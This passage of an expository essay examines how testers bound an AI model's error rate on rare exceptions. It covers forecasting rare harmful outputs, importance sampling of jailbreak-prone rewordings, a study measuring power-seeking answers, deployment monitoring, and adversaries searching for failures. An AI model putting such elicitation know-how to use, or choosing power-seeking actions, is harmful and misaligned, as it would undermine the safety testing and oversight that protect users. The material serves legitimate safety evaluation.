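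They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model must generate falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the Good–Turing estimate. The most important assumption is calibration, which roughly means that the model generates statements about as often as they occur in real text. If half of the lunch reports in its training data appear only once, about half of the lunch reports it generates will be false. They find no statistical reason for such errors on systematic facts, and further training can reduce the errors on arbitrary ones.

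Everyday exceptions include both types. A model that understands engines can work out what a potato in the tailpipe does to a car, and probably what a wasps' nest there does, but not that one particular car starts only if someone holds the gear lever to the left. A good model may handle nearly all of the 4 percent if it consists mostly of unfamiliar objects obstructing familiar machinery. If it consists mostly of quirks of individual cars, general knowledge won't be enough, and the best answer may be to abstain.

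### Forecasting from near failures

Counting kinds depends only on whether each item was new. A test of a language model can reveal more, because a model may give different answers to the same question. A model that answers a question correctly once might do so every time, or 99 times out of 100.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra information to predict failures that no test has shown. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's output for that query shows a specified behavior, such as giving dangerous information. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly produce a harmless answer in a single test, but it is much more likely to elicit the behavior than a query at one in a billion.

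The forecast concerns how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. They assume the one named after Emil Gumbel. In that case, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line for high scores:

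ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the share of queries that exceed it, and then extends the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n will exceed, even if n is much larger than the number of queries tested.

Here is an invented example in which a tester has measured the first two rows and uses the line to forecast the others.

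| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

In powers of ten, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and along the line it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in queries.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, which lacked the later training. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer per topic, because this takes much less computation than generating and grading thousands of answers.

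The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a system look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through only ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the points follow a straight line.

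They also tried the method on ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, and measured how likely the model then was to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no test instruction had pushed that probability above 50 percent, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

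All these results assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool, and they did not study changes in the distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies the method outside language models, also splits each set of tasks at random into a small part for fitting and a large part that stands in for deployment. A random split is a fair test of whether the method extrapolates to more cases of the same kind, but it does not test other kinds of cases.

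### Measuring very rare outputs

Forecasting requires knowing each query's elicitation probability, and measuring a small probability by repetition takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

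To avoid generating 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, q(x) its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

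(1/k) × sum of [ p(x) / q(x) ] × h(x).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives the same harmful answers half the time. Each harmful answer is then 5,000 times as likely under the altered model, so it counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimated rate for the original model is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time.

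In their experiments, importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's internals and an automated judge that recognizes harmful answers. Dorman and Gillman (2026) pursue the same goal with a different sampling method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, because events that never occur in development can become common once enough people use a model.

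Angell and colleagues then reworded the requests without trying to trick the model, producing 25 versions of each. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19 percent in the riskiest rewording. So a tester who has asked about a potato one way can't assume the model is equally reliable when a user phrases the question differently.

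They also used a random 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the risk from the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But each original request had 25 versions, so almost every original would have had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts about new kinds of request.

### Errors that give no warning

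These methods could be useful for commonsense questions. For a yes-or-no question, a tester can often read off the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer, so they don't need to sample thousands of answers. If the model is almost certain about flat batteries, slightly less certain about snow in the exhaust and even less certain about potatoes, the highest probabilities it assigns to wrong answers would give some warning of errors on stranger obstructions, even if it passes all 3,000 items.

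But a model may be certain to make a commonsense error in one odd situation and never make it elsewhere. Suppose a model is always wrong about cars with a potato in one of two tailpipes, which make up one case in 10,000, and is almost perfectly reliable otherwise. A test of 1,000 items has a 90 percent chance of containing no such car. Suppose the riskiest item in 100 has an error probability of one in 10 trillion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in a trillion. Extending the line through these two points to 100,000 cases gives a highest error probability of about one in 17 billion. The true figure is almost certainly 1, because about ten of those cases will involve such a car.

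A better curve would not solve this, because Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can estimate the probability of exceeding a sample's highest value to within a fixed proportion for every distribution. Forecasters have to assume that the tail continues in some regular way. Jones and colleagues had evidence for that assumption in the behaviors they studied, but that evidence doesn't automatically apply to mistakes about cars.

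There is some reason to expect failures to refuse harmful requests to differ from commonsense errors. A model that refuses a harmful request often still has the harmful answer available, because training has made that answer unlikely without removing it. Small changes in wording can then make it more likely. A model that has learned a wrong rule about tailpipes may have no competing answer, so it could be right on every case the rule fits and just as confident when it gets the exception wrong.

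Importance sampling on the model's answers doesn't solve this problem either. It reduces the number of samples needed to measure the error rate on a given question, but someone still has to supply the question. A tester could apply the same idea to the questions themselves, by oversampling unusual situations and giving each one less weight. Suppose a search marks 1 percent of the stored descriptions as unusual, and the tester draws half of the 3,000 items from those. If the model gets all 1,500 right, that limits errors in the marked group to 0.2 percent of that group, or 0.002 percent of all cases. Any exception that the search failed to mark is in the other 99 percent, where the tester now has about half as many items as before.

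Known errors can help a tester judge whether to trust a forecast. If an earlier version of the model was wrong about the second tailpipe, the tester can change that situation gradually, for example by shrinking the potato or blocking the second pipe halfway, and see how the probability of a wrong answer changes. A gradual rise would suggest that near failures give warning of real ones. If the probability jumps from almost zero to almost one, low probabilities of error on the other items are poor evidence that no such error remains.

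## Exceptions with no agreed distribution

The first premise of the sampling argument is that some distribution D describes the cases the system will meet in use. McCarthy (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, gave a reason not to assume this. A probabilistic theory needs a sample space, the set of outcomes it treats as possible. For a die, this is usually the six faces, because someone has already used common sense to leave out the case where the die rolls down a drain. McCarthy argued that people make such decisions before a theory exists, but that a program with human-level intelligence would have to make them itself.

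Whoever writes a test item has already selected some of the relevant facts for the system. If an item mentions that the neighbor's children have been pushing potatoes into exhaust pipes, its writer has picked that fact out of everything that is true of the street. A real driver might notice a potato on the sidewalk, a parking notice, a wet seat and many other things without knowing which of them matter. McCarthy thought this uncertainty was typical of everyday problems, whereas an astronomy textbook can state at the outset that only a body's mass, position and velocity matter. If a model answers all 3,000 descriptions correctly, part of the reason might be that each one contains little except the relevant facts.

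### One question, several error rates

McCarthy also gave the example of someone hired to build a bird cage. The builder assumes the cage needs a top, but drops the assumption on learning that the bird is a penguin. Some people thought the builder was relying on a probability, and McCarthy objected that they had not worked out which probabilities to use. The relevant probability could be the share of all birds that fly, the share of pet birds that fly, or the share among birds whose owners need a custom-built cage. The customer's bird belongs to all three groups, and the shares probably differ.

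Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event's probability can depend on how we classify it, and we can classify any event in many ways. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this affects every account of probability that gives useful guidance, although it is often seen as a difficulty only for people who define probabilities as frequencies.

The problem arises for a tester too. Suppose a woman comes home in January after three weeks away and asks a model whether her hybrid car will start. The tester has graded a huge number of earlier questions and sorted them into groups, with these invented results:

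| Group of questions | Model's error rate |
|---|---|
| All everyday actions | 0.1% |
| Starting a car | 0.3% |
| Starting a car in freezing weather | 1% |
| Starting a hybrid | 4% |
| Starting a hybrid in freezing weather after three weeks | no questions graded |

The woman's question belongs to every group in the table. Tenenberg and Weber's agent would use the narrowest group with good enough data, but neither the freezing-weather group nor the hybrid group is narrower than the other. The tester can't work out the rate for hybrids in freezing weather from the rates for those two groups. If fewer than one freezing-weather question in 100 is about a hybrid, and fewer than one hybrid question in 25 is about freezing weather, the model could be wrong on all the questions about hybrids in freezing weather or on none of them. Each further fact about the car puts it in a smaller group, so McCarthy's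 critic can keep adding facts until the tester has no data left.

Even if a tester cares only about the average over all users and not about this woman, that average also depends on the population. If about one car in 20 is a hybrid, and the model errs on 0.1 percent of questions about other cars, its average error rate for all cars is 0.3 percent. In a city where half the cars are hybrids, the same model would err on about 2 percent.

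Hájek responds by treating every probability as conditional. On this view, a model has an error rate only for questions from a particular source. This removes the puzzle about which rate is the true one, but, as Hájek acknowledges, people still have to decide which rate to rely on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) is more optimistic about systems that make many predictions at once, arguing that statistical tools can efficiently minimize the problem at that scale, although they can't solve it for one individual. The tester with a huge number of graded questions can check hybrids, freezing weather and many other groups. An ideal group would be so uniform that no way of dividing it changed the error rate. But this condition covers every possible division, and the paper points out that nobody can find such a group, or even verify one, with finite data and computation.

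### Where test items come from

Few published tests draw their items at random from a stated population. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Bean and colleagues regard the items in any benchmark as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible items. The makers of more than half of the benchmarks defined such a set and deliberately picked at least some of their items from it. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks drew any items at random from a defined set, and 7 percent, or about 31 benchmarks, drew all their items that way. In 27 percent, at least some items came from whatever dataset was easy to get. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rule of three does not apply to a benchmark whose items were not drawn at random, even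 when a model gets every item right.

Random sampling would not be enough either. Bean and colleagues focus mainly on construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. One of their examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because students take it without calculators. A random sample of AIME questions would support a sound bound on a model's error rate on AIME questions, but it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers. Commonsense tests may have a similar bias, because item writers who need a definite answer will tend to avoid situations where it is hard to tell what would happen.

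Psychologists were arguing about the same issue long before language models. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory, which treats a test as a sample from a "universe" of questions, testers and occasions that would have served equally well, and tries to estimate a person's average score over that universe, called the universe score. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a study in which two interviewers independently interviewed 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety. Lasting differences between survivors accounted for a variance of 1.84, and inconsistency in what the interviewers learned from different survivors accounted for 1.82. The theory works well for detecting that a score depends heavily on who asked the questions, but only for the kinds of variation that the researchers included.

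Jane Loevinger, another psychologist, objected in 1965 to all theories that assume random sampling of test items. She wrote that the actual process is "almost invariably expert selection rather than random sampling". Her deeper objection was that a population needs some system for indexing its members, even if nobody could ever finish the index, because otherwise there is nothing to draw from at random. Everyday situations have no index comparable to an electoral register of voters.

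The nearest thing to an agreed distribution may be a theory of what common sense covers. Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs collected planning strategies from ten domains, found 988 terms common to all of them and grouped these into 48 areas, such as time, space and emotions. In *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022) complained that many commonsense tests were ad hoc and built their own around nine of these areas. They chose eight of the nine partly because human annotators had agreed well when using them as labels. Building a test around such areas makes it more balanced, but a list of areas doesn't specify how often each comes up in life. It also doesn't list the exceptions within an area, so a test could have hundreds of items about physical objects and none about tailpipes.

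### Whether the missing items are like the written ones

Shavelson and Webb's reply to Loevinger relies on exchangeability, a concept from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Items are exchangeable if reordering them does not change the probability of any pattern of results. A tester who considers the written items exchangeable with the unwritten ones may treat them as a random sample, without any index. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if each item had been drawn independently from a single distribution, perhaps an unknown one. A tester who accepts exchangeability therefore has the distribution that the sampling argument requires.

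That is a reasonable judgment for many tests. If a teacher writes 50 two-digit multiplication problems, the next 50 will probably be much the same. The judgment is much less reasonable for exceptions, because the unwritten items include ones the writers could not think of. People hardly ever think or write about a hawk over the exhaust stack, so it is missing from the test and might also be missing from the model's training data.

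McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, gives another reason for doubt, although he defends the idea of an unlimited domain of items as a foundation for much of test theory. He thinks writing items is not like drawing people at random from a population, even when the writer has a clear definition to follow. He conjectures that people commonly write the best items first, and that later items fit the definition less clearly and start to fall into separate groups. If so, the order matters and the items aren't exchangeable. He adds that there may be no rule for deciding what belongs in the domain, and that some domains soon run out of items, such as the keys of Beethoven's symphonies, which allow only nine.

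A tester can partly check exchangeability by hiring a second team of writers who have not seen the first team's work. Suppose the model answers all of the first team's 3,000 items correctly but gets 40 of the second team's 3,000 wrong. If all 6,000 items were exchangeable, the chance that all 40 errors would fall in the second set is less than one in a trillion, so the tester should reject the assumption. Errorless performance on both sets would be better evidence than on one, but it would not cover exceptions that both teams overlooked, and teams with similar backgrounds probably overlook similar things.

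*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses part of this problem by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the broader universe of similar questions. If the 3,000 items are the whole benchmark and the model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 100 percent. The rule of three puts its generalized accuracy at 99.9 percent or more, provided that the items are a random sample of that universe.

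The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a comparison between models. NIST researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must account for the choice of questions.

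But generalized accuracy measures performance on questions similar to those in the benchmark, which differs from accuracy in use. The choice of items therefore largely determines the population of questions. It is unclear whether a question about a hawk is similar to questions about potatoes, and a tester who has never thought of hawks won't consider whether it is. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on separate draft guidance until the end of March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the draft advises testers to qualify their claims and not to apply results beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

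### Carrying a bound over to new cases

A tester who knows how the cases in use differ from the test cases can sometimes adjust the bound. Let D be the distribution the tester sampled, D′ the distribution of cases in use, and E the set of cases the system gets wrong. The error rate is P_D(E) under D and P_D′(E) under D′. Assume for now that each case has the same right answer in both.

One adjustment uses the total variation distance between D and D′, written TV(D, D′). This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. Since E is one of those sets,

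P_D′(E) ≤ P_D(E) + TV(D, D′).

Suppose one case in 10,000 in the test population has a potato in the tail pipe, but the model's users live near the tail pipe marauder, and one in 20 of their cases has one. If nothing else changes, the distance between the two populations is just under 5 percentage points, so a bound of 0.1 percent on the error rate in the test population becomes a bound of about 5.1 percent in use. The model's actual error rate might be much lower, but it would be close to the bound if the model were always wrong about potatoes.

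The other adjustment uses the largest factor by which any case becomes more likely. If no case is more than w times as likely under D′ as under D, then adding up the probabilities of all the cases in E gives

P_D′(E) ≤ w × P_D(E).

The table starts from the 0.1 percent bound that 3,000 clean items support. The last column shows how many clean items the tester would need for a bound of 1 percent in use.

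| Largest increase in any case's probability (w) | Highest error rate in use | Clean items needed for a 1% bound in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 10 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 100%, so no information | 300,000 |

The earlier bound on exceptions is a special case, because when exceptions make up one case in 1,000, sampling only from them makes each one 1,000 times as likely to be drawn.

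Which formula gives the tighter bound depends on what changed. Near the marauder, potatoes are 500 times as likely, so the second formula gives a bound of 50 percent, while the first gives 5.1 percent. If a developer instead releases a model in only half of the country it was tested for, half of the cases disappear and the others become twice as likely. The total variation distance is then 50 percentage points, so the first formula gives a bound of 50.1 percent, while the second gives 0.2 percent.

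Both formulas require knowledge that testers often lack. Users rarely type a message identical to one in the test, so if every wording is a separate case, D and D′ hardly overlap and neither formula is useful. The tester can instead group messages by kind and compare how common each kind is in D and D′. But this works only if the mixture of cases within each kind stays the same, which is another assumption about cases nobody has examined.

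No finite w covers new cases, meaning those with zero probability under D, because any multiple of zero is zero. The first formula still bounds the overall average error, but only by allowing for an error on every new case. If new cases make up 2 percent of use, they add 2 percentage points to the bound, however well the system did on the test. For the new cases alone, the total variation distance from D is 1, so the system could be wrong about all of them.

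The right answers can also change while the cases stay the same. Suppose a test item is whether a subway gate will open when a man holds his phone against it. In 2005 the answer was no in most cities, but now it is yes in many. A model that learned the old answer would start making errors even if w were 1 and the total variation distance were zero.

### Using records of real questions

A developer whose model already has users can avoid many of these difficulties by sampling from the model's logs. A log lists every question users sent, so it is the kind of index Loevinger asked for. If the tester draws 3,000 of last month's questions at random and the model answered them all correctly, the 0.1 percent bound holds for last month's questions. The tester doesn't have to decide which situations are possible or which questions are similar. The log also includes exceptions that no item writer would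 have thought of, as often as users asked about them. McCarthy's doubts about whether a situation has a probability don't matter, because the tester is only estimating a proportion in a finite list.

Sampling from a log of users' questions works well for measuring accuracy on last month's questions. It does not help before the first release, when there is no log, and a log from an older system contains the questions that people thought were worth asking that system. A log also leaves out situations that people don't ask about. Most drivers don't ask whether a car that seems normal will start, so a log of questions is a poor sample of the situations that a system controlling cars would have to handle.

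Even for a model that answers questions, the developer wants to know how accurate it will be next month. They can estimate that from the logs only if the distribution of questions stays nearly the same, much as Valiant's guarantees depend on a fixed distribution.

New technology can break this assumption, but often slowly. For example, some modern cars can't be driven while they install a software update. Logs from before such cars existed don't contain this exception. If it accounts for 0.5 percent of next year's questions, and the model is always wrong about it, the bound on average error rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Most users would hardly notice, but owners of those cars would. A new sample of 3,000 questions would contain about 15 such questions, so a developer who keeps sampling should find the problem quickly.

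A change of users can be more sudden. Suppose a company launches its model in Arizona, where one question in 1,000 is about freezing weather, and then expands to Minnesota, where the figure is one in 10. The Arizona test allows an error rate of 0.1 percent, so the model could pass it while getting every question about freezing weather wrong. It would then get one question in 10 wrong in Minnesota. The company knows that it is expanding and can test the model on cold weather first. If the model answers 300 random questions about freezing weather without an error, its error rate on such questions is at most 1 percent. The company would have no such warning if a popular video brought in thousands of owners of 50-year-old cars.

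The hardest change in users' questions to deal with is one that the system causes by performing well. Suppose 1 percent of questions are hard, and the model errs on 10 percent of these and on none of the others. Its average error rate is 0.1 percent. As users come to trust it, they stop asking about things they could easily check and ask more hard questions. If hard questions increase to 20 percent, the average error rate rises twentyfold to 2 percent, although the model has not changed and nobody is trying to trick it.

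Trust in the model can also change what users write. At first, a careful driver may walk around the car before asking whether it will start, and mention the potato in the exhaust. Later she may ask without looking. Her message is then the same as one about a normal car, and the model will probably say yes. An old log may contain few such messages from drivers with a blocked exhaust, because users used to check. Advertising a successful test can contribute to this change.

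The obvious remedy is to sample regularly. In March 2026, NIST researchers wrote in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that there was a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. At a minute each, grading 3,000 answers a week would take 50 hours, which many companies could afford to pay for. If the error rate rose to 2 percent, the grader would find the first error after 50 answers on average. By then, other users would have received wrong answers too. That delay is probably acceptable for advice about starting cars, but it would not be if a single error could kill someone.

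The developer could also use past weeks to estimate how often the error rate jumps. After 50 weeks without a jump, the rule of three puts the chance of one next week at up to about 6 percent. But this treats the weeks as independent draws from a single population. If the developer is about to release the model in another country, the past 50 weeks may be the wrong reference class for the next week.

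## Exceptions chosen by an opponent

A model's error rate can rise simply because its users change, but it can rise much further when some of them want it to fail. Suppose a breakdown company lets customers ask a model whether their car will start, and promises a free tow to anyone whose car doesn't start after the model answers yes. If the model errs on one question in 1,000 and customers ask 100,000 questions a month, the company should expect no more than about 100 tows a month. Then a customer posts a video of the model answering yes for a car with two blocked tailpipes. Anyone who wants a free tow can now block both pipes and ask. The model hasn't changed, but it is wrong every time one of these customers asks.

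Like these customers, McCarthy's critic, the inventive dunce and the tail pipe marauder deliberately pick cases that cause trouble. Average error is therefore the wrong measure of how well a system will cope with them.

### Averages and maximums

If e(x) is the probability that a system answers case x wrongly, the average error is the average of e(x) over D, and the worst-case error is the largest e(x) in a stated set of cases.

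A worst-case claim is that the system is right on every case in the set, however improbable, so its worst-case error is zero. Average error can't be higher than worst-case error, but it can be far lower. If one car in 10 million has two blocked tailpipes, and a model is always wrong about those cars and right about all others, its average error is one in 10 million and its worst-case error is 100 percent.

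An opponent's choice of questions is an extreme change in distribution. Someone who asks only about cars with two blocked tailpipes makes those cars 10 million times as likely as they were under D. Multiplying the tester's 0.1 percent bound by 10 million gives a number far above 100 percent, so the bound no longer limits the error rate.

### Two systems with the same test results

A perfect score on a test can't by itself establish a worst-case claim, however long the test is. Suppose a finite test set omits at least one possible case, x*. Let f be a system that is right about every case, and let g be a system that gives the same answers as f except on x*, where it gives the opposite answer.

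The two systems give the same correct answer to every test item, so any method that relies only on those answers must give the same result for both. If it accepts f as right about everything, it also accepts g, which is wrong about x*.

With thirty yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,073,741,824 possible cars. A test of 3,000 cars leaves out 1,073,738,824 of them, and a system can answer each of those in two ways. So 2^1,073,738,824 systems would pass the test, and only one of them is right about every car.

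Choosing each item in light of the earlier answers doesn't help a tester distinguish f from g. They answer identically until someone asks about x*, so the tester would ask them both the same questions. Random selection prevents an opponent from knowing in advance which cases the test will omit, but a system that is wrong about only one rare case will still nearly always pass.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to show that a system is right about everything in a finite pool. If the pool holds two million equally likely descriptions, the bound on average error must fall below one in two million to rule out even one mistake. That takes about six million random draws without an error, whereas checking every description once takes two million checks.

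A tester may reasonably find g far-fetched. Programs seldom get one arbitrary case wrong for no reason, and someone who knows how a system works can often rule out systems like g. The proof then no longer applies, because it needs both f and g to be possible. But the test results can't supply the knowledge that rules out g.

### What an error rate tells an attacker

If a model's average error is above zero, it can get at least one question wrong, and someone who keeps searching will find one. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, an opponent who asks random questions needs 1,000 attempts on average. At one in a million, a program that asks one random question a second needs just under 12 days on average.

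An opponent can also keep asking questions after the tester has stopped. A model that errs on one case in 30,000 has about a 90 percent chance of answering all 3,000 items in a random sample correctly. An opponent needs only one error, and will find about ten by asking 300,000 random questions.

A low average error gives some protection because it slows this kind of blind search, but few opponents would search blindly. They can start with questions that earlier models got wrong, or reword a promising question many times. Angell and colleagues found that even 25 rewordings can include one that is far more likely to succeed.

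### Limiting the total number of mistakes

Some guarantees need no sampling distribution. They apply to a system that keeps learning while people use it, and they limit the total number of mistakes it can make, even if an opponent picks every question. In each round, the opponent describes a car, the system predicts whether it will start, and someone then reveals the right answer.

The simplest method starts with a list of N possible rules, one of which is correct. The system predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, then crosses out every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the system can make at most log₂ N mistakes.

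Suppose a description covers a million conditions, any of which may be present, and a car fails to start if and only if it has at least one of five particular conditions. There are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to choose the five, each giving a possible rule, so the majority method makes at most 92 mistakes. But no computer could keep track of that many rules.

In 1988 the computer scientist Nick Littlestone published a practical alternative called Winnow. It stores one weight for each of the n conditions, and every weight starts at 1. In one simple version, the system predicts that a car won't start if the weights of the conditions present add up to at least n. After each mistake it adjusts them:

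1. If it predicted that the car would start and the car didn't, it doubles the weights of all the conditions present.
2. If it predicted that the car wouldn't start and the car did, it sets those weights to zero.

Let k be the number of conditions that really stop a car. Their weights never drop to zero, because a car that starts has none of them. Every missed breakdown doubles at least one of these k weights. A weight that has reached n can't double again, because it alone makes the system predict a breakdown. The number of missed breakdowns is therefore at most k × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up.

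False alarms are limited too. The total weight starts at n, each missed breakdown adds less than n, and each false alarm removes at least n. There can therefore be at most one more false alarm than there are missed breakdowns, which gives

total mistakes ≤ 2k × log₂ n + 1.

With a million conditions and five that matter, this is 201 mistakes, no matter how many questions the opponent asks or in what order.

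The bound grows so slowly with n that a designer can include very many irrelevant conditions. Valiant made tolerance of irrelevant conditions central to his architecture for common sense, and named Winnow as one way its gates could learn. He also suggested adding gates for pairs of conditions, which allows for exceptions to exceptions, such as a potato in a tailpipe combined with the absence of a second tailpipe. If a system has 1,000 conditions, adding their absences and all the pairs gives about two million features. With five relevant features, this raises the bound only from 101 mistakes to 211.

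However, a mistake bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Even after a tester sees 3,000 correct answers, the system could still make all 201 mistakes.

The system also has to learn the right answer after each question. A model that its developer has stopped training will repeat a mistake every time the opponent repeats the question. Even if the system keeps learning, 201 mistakes might be tolerable for questions about starting cars but not for questions about whether a reactor is safe.

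The most serious limitation for the qualification problem is that a rule of the assumed form has to fit the world. The million conditions can include many that nobody expects to matter, but the designer must be able to describe each one. If a hawk drops something on the exhaust and no condition covers it, two cars with the same description can behave differently. An opponent who controls the hawk can then cause any number of mistakes.

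### Declining to answer

A system can also protect itself from an opponent by abstaining. In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed that a learner should be allowed to reply "I don't know" but should never give a wrong answer. They called such a learner reliable. To be useful as well, it should seldom abstain on cases from its training distribution.

A system can be reliable if it keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and answers only when all of them agree. If the true rule is among them, their unanimous answer must be right in every case, including one an opponent chose.

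Suppose again that certain unknown conditions each stop a car. Once a car with a parking notice on its windshield has started, the learner knows that parking notices are harmless. Once a car whose only unusual feature was a potato in its tailpipe has failed to start, the learner knows that a potato there stops a car. When it first hears of a wasps' nest in a tailpipe, some of the rules that fit the earlier cases predict that the car will start and others predict that it won't, so the learner abstains.

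In this example, if each car has at most one unusual condition, the learner abstains exactly when that condition is new to it, so its abstention rate is the missing mass. In the sample where 120 of the 3,000 items were the only ones of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate of that rate is about 4 percent. An opponent can no longer get a wrong answer from the learner, but can make it useless by describing a new object every time, which raises the abstention rate to 100 percent.

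Reliability also depends entirely on the assumption about the rule. Suppose damp in the ignition and a partly blocked exhaust are each harmless alone, but together they stop the engine. After seeing cars start with each problem separately, the learner will confidently predict that a car with both will start. A designer could avoid this mistake by having the learner consider every conceivable rule. But then, by the argument about f and g, for every case the learner hasn't seen, some of the remaining rules will give different answers, so it can answer only for cases it has already seen.

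Requiring a learner to make no errors can make even simple problems unlearnable. Suppose a machine starts only when the temperature is within some unknown interval, and it has failed to start at every temperature in the examples. A tiny interval between two of those temperatures would fit every example, so a reliable learner has to abstain at every new temperature.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) relaxed the requirement. Its algorithm learns from labeled examples drawn from a distribution P and receives a batch of unlabeled test questions. An opponent can pick any questions, and can have unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system. Earlier work had assumed that an opponent could make only small changes to ordinary examples.

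The algorithm abstains on some questions and answers the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee a low error rate on the test questions and a low abstention rate on questions from P. They note that nobody had previously proved such a guarantee, even for intervals on a line.

A system can find where to abstain by looking for two rules that fit the training examples about equally well but disagree on many of the test questions. If all the training examples come from temperatures between −10 and 35 degrees, an interval that starts at −10 and one that starts at −50 can both fit. They disagree about a question at −40, which suggests that the training examples don't determine the answer. When two rules disagree on only a few test questions, the disagreement can't cause many errors, so the system can answer those questions.

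This guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a class with a limited VC dimension, the measure of simplicity that Barber and colleagues used for groups of patients. It still limits only the average error, now taken over the opponent's own questions. If the limit is 1 percent and the opponent submits 1,000 questions, up to ten answers may be wrong. The breakdown company could accept that if each wrong answer costs it one tow, but a bank couldn't if one wrong answer could open its vault.

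### An opponent with a limited budget

Another approach keeps random sampling but lets an opponent choose which situations are exceptions, as long as the exceptions are rare in total. *Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples* (Juba, 2016) applies this idea to abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a plausible explanation. For example, a mechanic who hears that a driver turned the key and the engine didn't run might infer that the tank is empty.

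Juba's program starts with every combination of up to k conditions as a possible explanation, and crosses out a combination if it holds in any example where the thing to be explained doesn't. This can leave odd explanations on the list. If no example has both low wiper fluid and a bad tire, that combination remains a possible reason why an engine might not run. Juba describes a stricter version that also removes combinations that appear in no example.

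Crossing out a combination after one counterexample is too strict for everyday rules. If the program is searching for a condition that makes engines run, a single dead battery would eliminate "the driver turned the key". Juba attributes this difficulty to the qualification problem and allows each combination a limited number of counterexamples. He assumes nothing about which situations are counterexamples, so an opponent could have picked them.

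This tolerance increases the possible error rate. In Juba's example, there are about 100 possible combinations and exceptions occur 0.1 percent of the time, so the best rule fails 0.1 percent of the time. The rule that the program finds could fail about 10 percent of the time. This rate is about 100 times higher because the program can accept each of the 100 combinations despite a different set of counterexamples, and the union bound adds the error rates from all of them.

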